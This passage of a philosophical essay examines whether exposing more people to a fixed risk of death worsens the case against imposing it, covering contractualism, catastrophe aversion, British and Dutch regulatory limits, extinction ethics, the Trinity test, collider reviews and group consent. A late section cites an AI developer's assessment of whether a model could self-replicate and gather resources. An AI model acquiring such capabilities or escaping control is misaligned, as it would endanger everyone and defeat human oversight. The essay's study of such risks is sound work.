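The ex ante view faces an objection when helping many people means abandoning one. Francis imagines a choice between saving Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die, and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Before the draw, each New Yorker has a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, while Ted's death is certain. If a person's complaint weakens as their risk falls, and no number of very weak complaints can outweigh a very strong one, then Ted should be saved and the 800 left to die. Francis considers this objection decisive. By the same reasoning, a project that was sure to save Ted would be permissible even if it exposed all eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about 8,000 of them.

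Frick sees the problem, and in one of his examples *p* stays fixed while *N* grows. A trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer, cutting each future worker's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 future workers, the safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would still rescue the miner because no worker has as strong a complaint as he does. With 1,000 workers, it would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that at some number like this the rescuers should let the miner die.

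Frick's solution is to allow a second kind of reason. Individual complaints, which he calls reasons of equity, favour saving the trapped miner however many workers there are. But rescuers also have reasons to promote well-being, which can outweigh these complaints if enough lives are at stake. On his view, *N* can therefore change what someone ought to do without making anyone's complaint stronger.

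Francis replies that this makes the complaints unnecessary. If reasons of well-being simply added up, enough headaches would outweigh a death, so Frick needs a rule about which harms can outweigh which. Once he has a rule that gives the right answer about Ted and the miners, he could apply it to every case and drop the complaints. Rüger adds that an ex post theorist could also appeal to well-being, by saying that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss of it to accept for the sake of 1,000 lives. If either side can appeal to outside principles whenever its theory gives an unwelcome answer, the theory becomes hard to test. Frick could answer that complaints still explain who, if anyone, has been wronged, which a total of well-being can't do.

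Rüger also argues that the ex ante view tacitly allows the aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. In his example, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other twenty-five. Their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will slightly disfigure those hostages for life. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist must spare her.

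Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Rüger scores death at 0, disfigurement at 9.5 and full health at 10. The single fatal shot gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. So on the ex ante view, the person in the ordinary box should die to prevent twenty-five minor injuries.

Rüger's case gives contractualists a reason to worry about the ex ante view, but it doesn't show that *N* matters once *p* is fixed. With twenty hostages, the same scores favour sparing the person in the ordinary box. With twenty-one the two options tie, and with more the scores favour the fatal shot. But each extra hostage also lowers everyone's chance of being in the fatal box, from 1 in 20 with twenty hostages to 1 in 26 with twenty-six. If the villain took fifty-two hostages and used two ordinary boxes, each hostage's risk would still be 1 in 26 and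 the answer would be the same as with twenty-six.

### Small risks of a great loss

Francis starts from partial aggregation, the view that claims may be added up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Many lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. On the standard ex ante view, a New Yorker's 1-in-10,000 risk of death isn't serious enough to count against a Texan's certain death. Many ex post theorists would agree when all New Yorkers share a single risk, since probably none of them will die.

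Francis's argument against the ex post view also uses a lottery. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies, so there is a 99% chance that someone will die. A rescuer can either stop the draw or protect 99 million other people from broken fingers. An ex post theorist must treat this case like one in which Ted alone holds 99 million tickets, and so must stop the draw. But suppose Bill is the only entrant and holds one ticket. His risk of death is one in 100 million, and surely the rescuer may protect the fingers instead. Car trips in America cause roughly one fatal injury per ten million trips, and some of the victims are pedestrians, yet it is still permissible to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital.

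Bill's risk is the same whether he enters alone or with millions of others. Yet on the ex post view, the broken fingers count against a risk to Bill alone but no longer count once enough other people enter. Francis objects that this fails to treat people as separate individuals. Otsuka defends the view on the grounds that anyone who dies will be a real person. Francis answers that none of the 99 million entrants has a 99% risk of death.

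The same principle answers the question about New York. If 800 victims of a lottery should take priority over Ted, each New Yorker's 1-in-10,000 risk must count against his certain death. That risk must still count if it is shared, because each person's chance of death is unchanged.

To make this consistent with the case of Bill, Francis argues that the strength of a claim can mean two things. How bad the harm would be if it happened determines whether the claim still counts against a much stronger one. The expected loss determines which weaker claims it excludes and how much it adds to the total. A small risk of death can therefore count against a certain death without making broken fingers irrelevant.

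On this view, *N* matters directly. Each New Yorker's claim adds a ten-thousandth of a death, so one million New Yorkers would balance the hundred Texans, and eight million outweigh them. But someone who gains on balance from a risky package has no claim against it, so vaccinating 100 million children is no harder to justify than vaccinating one. Exposing more people to a technology therefore does not make it objectionable if it is a good bet for all of them. When it is a bad bet for bystanders, each additional bystander strengthens the case against it, provided the benefits to others stay the same.

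The view also implies, uncomfortably, that sparing enough people a migraine can outweigh preventing a death. Suppose a random draw will pick one Californian to die, and a rescuer can either prevent the death or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian has only a tiny risk of dying, so the migraines count, and if there are enough Texans, the rescuer should spare them the migraines. Joe Horton thinks any version of partial aggregation with this result is inadequate.

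Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment, which makes up 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If it causes the same share of the 3.3 million deaths a year from air pollution, it kills 100 to 330 people a year. Yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers must stop making the systems. The case for stopping would seem stronger if production killed several known people with a rare allergy. This difference may explain why people tolerate some statistical deaths, but it also means that small conveniences for billions of people can count in favour of a deadly technology if nobody knows who will die.

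Steuwer doubts that tiny risks of death deserve this special status. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving one of them involves calling an ambulance, which puts others at a tiny risk. If that risk counts against a certain death, it breaks the tie, and the rescuer must let the person who needs the ambulance die. Suikkanen proposes a different compromise, which considers both the harms people finally suffer and the risks they live with.

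### Can ordinary risks be judged without numbers?

Fried thinks contractualists cannot regulate ordinary risks without counting numbers. On a strict ex post view, anyone who will turn out to be gravely harmed can veto a principle if the worst outcome under some alternative is less bad. Almost every useful activity eventually harms someone that badly, so this view leads to what John Broome called "moral gridlock". The ex ante view avoids gridlock, but when people face similar odds, each will prefer the rule with the best average result, which is also the rule that someone adding up everyone's gains and losses would choose. Fried concludes that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest work only in a few unusual cases.

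Scanlon would interrupt the World Cup broadcast to rescue Jones. But he would also let builders put up transmission towers to improve television reception, provided they took adequate precautions, even though some workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried suspects that he treats the cases differently because the rescuers know Jones is suffering, while nobody knows which worker will be hurt. She considers certainty a poor basis for a moral principle, because no act is absolutely certain to cause harm, and even a loaded gun may misfire.

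Her argument is persuasive about activities that benefit and endanger everyone alike. But by "numbers" she means both how many people a rule affects and how likely each is to gain or lose. When risks and benefits fall evenly, the ex ante view and aggregation give the same answer, and neither depends on *N*. They can disagree when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit. Fried regards such cases as exceptions among those involving bodily harm, because people usually can't tell in advance who faces unusual risks. But that is less true of new technologies. A pedestrian in Chandler could tell before any accident that the companies testing self-driving taxis stood to gain more from the trial than she did.

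The table shows what happens to the case against imposing a risk when *N* rises and *p* stays fixed.

| View | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Taurek: no adding up | No change | No change |
| Ex ante (Kumar, and Frick on complaints) | No change, because nobody's prospects get worse | No change |
| Frick's pluralism | Complaints stay the same, but reasons of well-being grow with the number of lives at stake | Same as for independent risks |
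| Ex post, judged by the strongest discounted complaint | Grows stronger until a victim is practically certain | No change, because a victim is no more likely |
| Steuwer: luckless and doomed victims | Grows stronger only if some people may already be doomed | No change |
| Francis: small risks of death count | Grows in proportion to *N* if each person loses on balance; no objection if each gains | Same as for independent risks |

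## One shared catastrophe or many separate deaths

Under most theories that compare individual complaints, a shared risk is no worse than independent risks of the same size. But engineers and regulators have often assumed that one accident killing a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents killing one each. If they are right, two projects can expose the same number of people to the same individual risk and still differ morally.

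If 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one, but the likely outcomes depend on how the risks are related.

| How the risks are related | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Two or more die | Average of deaths squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks one person to die | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Independent | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | about 2 |
| Shared | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% (all 1,000) | 1,000 |

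When eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴ if the risks are independent and 99.9999% if the risk is shared. Many real risks fall somewhere in between. Suppose the eight billion live in 8,000 regions of a million people, and each region has its own plant with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone there. There is then a 0.8% chance of losing at least one region and practically no chance of losing them all. Expected deaths are 8,000 in all three cases.

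In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), the economists Rheinberger and Treich call one risk more catastrophic than another if expected deaths are the same but the possible death tolls are more widely spread. Someone who prefers the narrower spread is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the wider one is catastrophe accepting, and someone who just counts deaths is neutral. A simple way to be averse is to measure an accident's badness by the square of the number killed, as in the last column. On that measure, the shared risk is about 500 times as bad as the independent ones.

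People can have ordinary reasons for preferring either to share a risk or to split it up. Rheinberger and Treich recall a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they take one each, one of them will die. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all surviving and a one-in-four chance of all dying. Each person's risk is the same either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together because that almost removes the prospect of bereavement. The American President and Vice President travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

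One reason concerns grief and the other concerns a job that needs someone left to do it, so neither is about the number of deaths. Both apply when a disaster wipes out a town. Few close relatives may remain to mourn, but nobody remains to run the school or rebuild the houses. Whether concentrating deaths makes them worse seems to depend on what else is lost with them.

### Equal risks and large accidents

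People who want to avoid large accidents often also want to share risk fairly. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that these aims conflict. Suppose two people's risks of death add up to 1. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. A fairer arrangement gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. For independent risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both people die is *p*₁ × *p*₂, which for a fixed total is largest when the risks are equal. Sharing the risk more equally therefore widens the spread of possible death tolls, which a catastrophe-averse person wants to avoid.

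Keeney's result applies to anyone who ranks outcomes by the number of deaths alone. Such a ranking treats the certain death of a particular person the same as the certain death of someone picked by lottery. A person who objects to the first as unfair must therefore object to the second, even though the lottery gives everyone the same risk and rules out a second death. If she can weigh fairness separately, she can choose the lottery and keep both the risk equal and the accident small.

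The lottery is possible only because its risks depend on one another, whereas Keeney assumed independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say this assumption gives his result "limited relevance for real world catastrophic events", and they extend it to dependent risks. For a technology that endangers everyone equally, sharing risk fairly hardly conflicts with avoiding catastrophe, because replacing one shared risk with separate risks of the same size would leave everyone's chances equal and make a catastrophe far less likely.

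Another drawback of catastrophe aversion is that it can lead a planner to reject a change that improves everyone's chances of survival, in order to prevent a pattern of deaths. Suppose the 1,000 people could exchange their independent 1-in-1,000 risks of death for a shared risk of 1 in 1,100. Each person would be more likely to live, but a planner who squares the number of deaths would refuse the exchange because the average of the squares would rise from about 2 to 909.

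Rheinberger and Treich find this tension throughout economists' formulas for ranking social outcomes. Formulas based only on each person's prospects are always neutral about catastrophe. Formulas that aren't neutral depend on the final pattern of deaths, and can rank an option higher even though it worsens everyone's prospects. They can also rank the more catastrophic option higher. For example, if what matters is that people end up equal, a coin toss that kills both of two people or neither is better than one that always kills one of them.

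The planner's best defence is that the 1,000 people care about more than their own chances of survival. If they also want their town to outlive them, the exchange might be bad for them after all. But then the town's survival is an additional good that she should identify and weigh. Squaring the number of deaths does this only crudely.

### How regulators count

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, set out limits on both individual risks and large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, the highest tolerable risk of death from an industrial activity is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Separately, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site is intolerable if it is estimated to be above 1 in 5,000 a year.

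HSE sets the second limit because a hazard may pose a low risk to any one person while "the totality of such risks across the affected population" is unacceptable. But HSE judges whether the total is acceptable by the social and political response to events such as rail disasters, so its reason is partly a prediction about public reaction.

The figure of 1 in 5,000 also comes from a political judgment. HSE based it on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE presents the limit as a guideline and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

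The limit covers only one size of accident. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of major chemical sites, extended it to other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number killed, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. This rule gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites was steeper, requiring an accident that killed ten times as many people to be a hundred times as rare.

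| People killed in one accident, at least | British limit, extended in proportion | Dutch orientation value for industrial sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The British limit still stands, though HSE's commitment to it has varied. In its guidance to chemical inspectors, since withdrawn, HSE reported that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. It also said it did not force companies to reduce risks that were objectionable only because many people might die together. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a different instruction, which is to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when judging whether a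 precaution costs too much. In June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the 2001 framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

The Dutch value was always non-binding. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities, the law limited the individual risk for homes near a hazardous site to one in a million a year, but gave only an "orientation value" for group risk, which the briefing describes as a measure of social disruption. Municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with group risk.

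A new Environment and Planning Act took effect in January 2024. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explained beforehand that the Act would no longer prescribe the calculated curve of frequencies against deaths. Authorities issuing permits must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The government made the change partly because an evaluation had found that the curve meant little to local politicians and citizens. Maps now show the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors.

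Some places still use the old value. In Zuid-Holland, the province that includes Rotterdam, the *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024) tells planners to justify a development more fully when it would exceed that value. It also suggests putting detached houses nearer to a hazard and denser housing farther away. A resident at a given distance faces much the same risk in a house as in a block of flats, so officials are clearly responding to *N* with *p* fixed. But someone neutral about catastrophe would give the same advice, because having fewer people near the hazard also means fewer expected deaths.

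### Does the public mind large accidents more?

Supporters of stricter limits on large accidents have often appealed to public opinion. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rarer, more severe ones that did less harm overall. Surveys mostly suggest the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion and three are mixed.

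In 1984 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes put a similar question to 222 people in a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought the separate accidents worse, but people who found the two equally bad could also have disagreed with the statement. A second question, about where to spend a fixed safety budget, avoids this problem. Only 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

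The exceptions may reflect who was asked and what the hazard was. One study found strong aversion to catastrophes among 22 senior French officials, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. Another found it for nuclear accidents. In a study of Swedish traffic safety, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person, while about 40% of public administrators favored each option.

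The early evidence for aversion came from a direct test of Keeney's conflict. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group with independent risks that had the same expected loss. When the group had 100 people, 100 of the 118 respondents accepted the certain death, which ruled out two or more deaths. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

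Some choices that count as catastrophe acceptance probably reflect a concern for fairness. In one scenario, a disease threatens 100 islanders, and a health officer has too little serum to protect them all fully. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. Ten deaths are expected either way. All but one of 53 respondents chose equal doses, which counts as the more catastrophic option because it raises the standard deviation of the death toll from 2.96 to 3. It seems unlikely that anyone was responding to such a small difference. They presumably didn't want to abandon the southerners.

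Wording can also change which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain partial rescue and a gamble on saving everyone. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain rescue. In a later version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain rescue.

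Most of the surveys concern fewer than 1,000 hypothetical deaths, so they are weak evidence of what people would think of a risk to millions. They do undermine the claim that regulators must be stricter about large accidents because the public demands it. One finding also suggests a reason not to defer to public opinion on this. In a study of road accidents, some respondents said planners should be held responsible for a series of small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance. That reasoning would excuse a company that takes a small risk with everyone's life, even though the company chose to take the risk, as a careless road planner does.

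### Everyone and almost everyone

A shared risk to everyone alive could end the human species, which independent one-in-a-million risks cannot do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills all of them. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and leave 80 million who could start again. The second would kill those 80 million too and prevent everything that might have followed.

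In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls further-loss views, such as Parfit's, both can be bad. On equivalence views, which Torres favours, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On these views, a catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst possible only because it has the highest death toll, and if humanity died out because everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad need have happened. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

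Parfit's extra loss depends on the share of humanity that dies, not on *N*. About twelve thousand years ago, the world's population was perhaps five million. A disaster that killed all of them would have prevented all later human history, while a war that killed a billion people today would not end humanity's future. On a further-loss view, the ancient disaster could be far worse, despite killing a two-hundredth as many people. The extra loss also begins before the share reaches 100%. Torres cites estimates that a human population needs somewhere between 150 and 40,000 members to avoid dying out, so a catastrophe with a few scattered survivors might be as final as one with none.

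The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a stronger conclusion without adding up future lives. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. People may risk what is their own, and they can't avoid risking some of what belongs to others, since nearly every action affects other people. A leader may even gamble with a nation's future to save it from destruction, though not to improve a tolerable situation. Torres explains that Jonas saw human beings as the "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" because they are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility, which would disappear with them. Jonas therefore required that the effects of an action be "not destructive of the future possibility of such life".

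Jonas's rule applies only to risks to all of humanity, so it doesn't become gradually stricter as more people are exposed. It would protect the last 10,000 people on Earth as firmly as eight billion, but it doesn't cover a project that endangers seven billion people and leaves a billion safe. People can't waive the rule by consenting, because Jonas denied that humanity has a right to commit suicide.

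Like proportional weighting, the rule has trouble with minute chances. If every chance of ending humanity counts, Jonas's rule forbids everything, including whatever might prevent a different catastrophe. If some chances are too small to count, his followers need a threshold, and they must argue about *p* again. Perhaps they could exclude dangers for which nobody can describe a plausible mechanism. The rule would then allow people to cross the street, but it would still have forbidden the first atomic bomb test, because the scientists involved could describe the mechanism very well.

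In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether most people share Parfit's view. Their 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. In the main design, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80%, or between 80% and 100%. In the American sample, only about 23% chose the second.

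The answers changed with the scenario. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, somewhat under half thought the final 20% made the greater difference. When the researchers told participants that survivors would build a far better world, about three-quarters did. The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and don't think much about the future unless prompted. The results therefore suggest that many people haven't considered Parfit's argument, not that most reject it. Whether they accept it also seems to depend partly on how good they expect the future to be.

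Equivalence views still count eight billion deaths, so the dispute affects whether to impose a risk mainly when *p* is so small that those deaths alone might not rule out the project. The first atomic test and the early collider experiments were both such cases.

### The Trinity test and the colliders

In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists began to worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues later wrote up a calculation comparing the rate at which fusion would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it, and they found that the losses should always be greater.

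Häggström presents their report, with its call for further work, as part of the deliberation before the Trinity test of July 1945, but he dates the report to 1946. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, also dates the investigation to 1946, and describes its subject as a thermonuclear explosion, which is far more powerful than the one at Trinity. So the people who approved the test had probably not read the call for further work, the sentence that makes them look most reckless. They did have earlier calculations and discussions, and Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million suggests that at least one of them considered how much risk would be too much.

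How strict Compton's limit of three in a million looks depends on whether one counts the people at risk. It is a thirty-third of the annual risk that HSE allows industry to impose on a member of the public, so for one person it would be unremarkable. But if HSE's limit on accidents with 50 deaths is extended in proportion to the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the tolerable frequency is about 1 in 230 billion a year. Compton's limit was some 700,000 times higher. HSE did not design its criterion for the end of the world, and the calculation shows only what follows from treating deaths in proportion. Still, even under a rule with no special aversion to catastrophe, a risk that is ordinary for one person can be far above the tolerable level when everyone shares it.

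Jonas's exception for leaders facing disaster would not have justified the Trinity test. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. Jonas also allowed a leader to risk only a nation, not humanity.

Weapons physicists were sometimes wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15 because, as Nielsen explains, they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert. The fallout caused deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen writes that he is glad they were wrong about the lithium and not about the nitrogen.

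Castle Bravo shows why very small calculated risks deserve suspicion. Suppose experts calculate that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁵, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million when the calculation is wrong, the overall risk is about one in a billion, a million times the calculated figure. Nearly all the danger then comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong, and making the original calculation more precise would not reduce it.

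The collider reviews tried to avoid this problem by looking for natural experiments. A committee appointed by Brookhaven relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that a dangerous strangelet could not form, but it also pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Kent found that, taken by itself, the committee's most conservative bound from such evidence allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths, compared with up to 120 for the bound based on exploding stars. The committee did not rest its case on that conservative bound.

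Kent's comparison with certain deaths doesn't depend on aversion to catastrophe, but someone who considers one catastrophe less bad than the same number of separate deaths could resist it. In a road safety study, Rheinberger estimated that people's choices fitted a rule in which badness is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. If that rule held for billions of deaths, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people would be only as bad as an accident certain to kill about four. If badness grew with the square of the number of deaths, as the Dutch criterion implies, the same chance would be as bad as an accident certain to kill about 850,000.

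Neither extreme is a credible guide to colliders. The road study concerned one to six deaths a year, and its respondents weren't judging the end of the world. The Dutch rule, extended to six billion deaths, would allow a frequency of about 3 in 10²³ a year, which no review could verify. Squaring the deaths at that scale therefore amounts to Jonas's prohibition. Kent's neutral standard is easier to defend because it doesn't rely on a number taken from chemical plant regulation or a survey about roads.

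A better reason to be stricter about a shared risk is that nobody can learn from it safely. Suppose the developers of a technology think each person's risk of death is one in a million, but it is really one in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the developers can start with 100,000 people. About 100 will die when the developers expected probably none, and they can stop before exposing the other eight billion. If a single event would kill everyone, a small trial offers no such protection. There is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens, which is also what the developers would almost certainly see if they were right, and a 0.1% chance that everyone dies and nobody is left to correct the mistake.

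On this argument, an estimate of *p* deserves less trust when experience can't correct it, so the evidence should be stronger before anyone acts on it. The argument doesn't assume that deaths are worse when they occur together. It is weaker for a shared risk confined to one town, because people in other towns would learn from the disaster.

Advanced AI could involve both kinds of risk. Häggström sees a similarity between the Konopinski report and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. Releasing a model gradually can reveal separate harms, such as bad medical advice, while few people are using it. Gradual release helps less against a danger that appears only once a model is capable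 enough to threaten everyone, and Häggström notes that researchers tend to keep discovering new capabilities for many months after a model's release.

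## Consent when many people are exposed

A developer could test a technology carefully, release it gradually and still never ask anyone whether they accept the risk. In medicine, failing to ask would normally make the act wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors may not perform a substantial procedure on a competent adult without her informed and voluntary agreement, even if they all recommend it and other people would benefit. An exception applies when her refusal would put other people in severe danger.

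If one person's refusal protects her from a serious risk, exposing a second unwilling person shouldn't take that protection away. But unanimous agreement gets harder as the group grows. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of *N* people refuses is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is about 4% for four people, 50% for 69 and 99% for 459. For an even chance of unanimity among eight billion people, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion.

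In practice people influence one another, so unanimity may sometimes be more likely than this. But a veto also gives people a reason to refuse a risk they don't mind. If a project is worth $1 billion to everyone else, any one person could hold out for a large share of the money.

### From one veto to a ban on large projects

These points seem to imply that nobody may carry out a project that exposes a large group to a serious risk. Any large group almost certainly includes someone unwilling. Nobody may expose an unwilling person to a serious risk, and exposing other people as well doesn't make it permissible to expose her.

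Häggström accepts that a universal veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people, and thinks it would have halted the technological progress that created so much wealth. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, finds the same problem in medical research. Almost any clinical trial affects people who aren't taking part, even if only by making parking harder to find. If these bystanders had the same protection as participants, any of them could stop the trial at any time.

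Steel therefore denies that people have a general right to refuse risks. He doesn't need his neighbours' permission to move into the flat above them, or a pedestrian's permission to drive past. Such a right would also produce contradictions. Suppose that if Steel drives, he slightly endangers a pedestrian, and if he stays at home, he slightly increases the chance that his floor collapses and kills the neighbour below. He must do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto.

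But Steel's examples involve tiny risks. A pedestrian has no right to veto a passing car, while the passengers in Häggström's taxi plausibly have a right to veto a 1% chance of death. Whether someone needs permission to impose a risk therefore depends on *p*, the risk to each person. If a risk is too small to require one person's permission, imposing it on a billion people doesn't require their permission either, although the expected number of deaths may still be a reason not to go ahead.

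Vetoes can also conflict over serious risks. Nobody is in danger when the taxi driver waits for the bridge to close, but some people may face worse heat or drought if a government decides against cooling the planet. The more people a decision affects, the more likely it is that every option will put someone in serious danger. A person who refuses then loses her veto because someone else has an equally strong objection to the alternative, not simply because she is outnumbered. She could still reply that creating a danger is worse than leaving one in place.

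It is harder to deny that a passenger still has a claim not to be endangered without her consent when other people are on board. If fifty-nine of the sixty passengers on a bus agree to jump a rising bridge and one refuses, the driver still shouldn't risk her life to save the others five minutes. If another passenger is having a heart attack and will die unless the bus reaches a hospital, many people would think the driver may jump. But that is because of what the sick passenger stands to lose, and the same would be true in a taxi carrying only the two of them.

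A large group can't all agree, but this matters only if the project can't leave out the people who refuse. A health service can offer a vaccine to 100 million families and let each one decline. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) similarly distinguishes largely individual risks, such as those of nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective risks, such as that of a nuclear meltdown, and traces the veto problem to collective risks.

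However, whether people can opt out is separate from whether their risks are correlated. Airline passengers share the risk of a crash, but each of them can decide not to board. The risks to pedestrians in Chandler from self-driving taxis were close to independent, yet pedestrians could opt out only by avoiding the streets. So a large *N* prevents individual consent only when exposing anyone means exposing everyone. The size of the group does not excuse a developer who could let people opt out but fails to.

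### Can a group consent?

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave three reasons in 2006 for not extending informed consent from medicine to groups. Unlike a hospital, which has a list of its patients, a company usually can't identify everyone its project will affect. The builder of a chemical plant, for example, doesn't know everyone who might one day breathe its fumes. Giving each of them a veto is also unrealistic, and Hansson doesn't think anything weaker counts as informed consent. A weaker arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", in his words as quoted by Häggström.

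Hansson's most important objection is that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help develop the alternatives. Villagers who may only say yes or no to a plant can't ask for a smaller one or a different site. When more people are affected, it is harder to identify them and get them all to agree, but Hansson's objection applies even to a village of twenty.

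Hansson allowed that informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. An AI company might then owe its users more than it owes the public. That would be strange if both groups face the same danger, because the users chose to deal with the company and the public did not.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, tried to preserve informed consent by letting a group of representatives decide for people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel points out that they don't say whether the representatives must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity may be too strict, but he doubts that a majority decision would still count as informed consent. Martin and Schinzinger also require developers to publish the information a rational person would need, but for a new technology that information may not exist yet.

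The philosopher Jukka Varelius defended collective informed consent against the objection that consent gives each person a veto, which is unsuitable for group decisions. He argued that a veto is appropriate for some collective decisions, and that in others each person's power should depend on how much she has at stake. A landowner shouldn't be able to veto the use of land that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive. By the same principle, someone who would lose her home to a dam should have more say than someone who would get slightly cheaper electricity.

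Varelius's proposal is attractive when a few people have much more to lose than everyone else. When eight billion people have equal stakes, it gives each of them one eight-billionth of the power over the decision. That may be a fair way to decide, but nobody can protect herself with so small a share, whereas a patient can protect herself by refusing consent.

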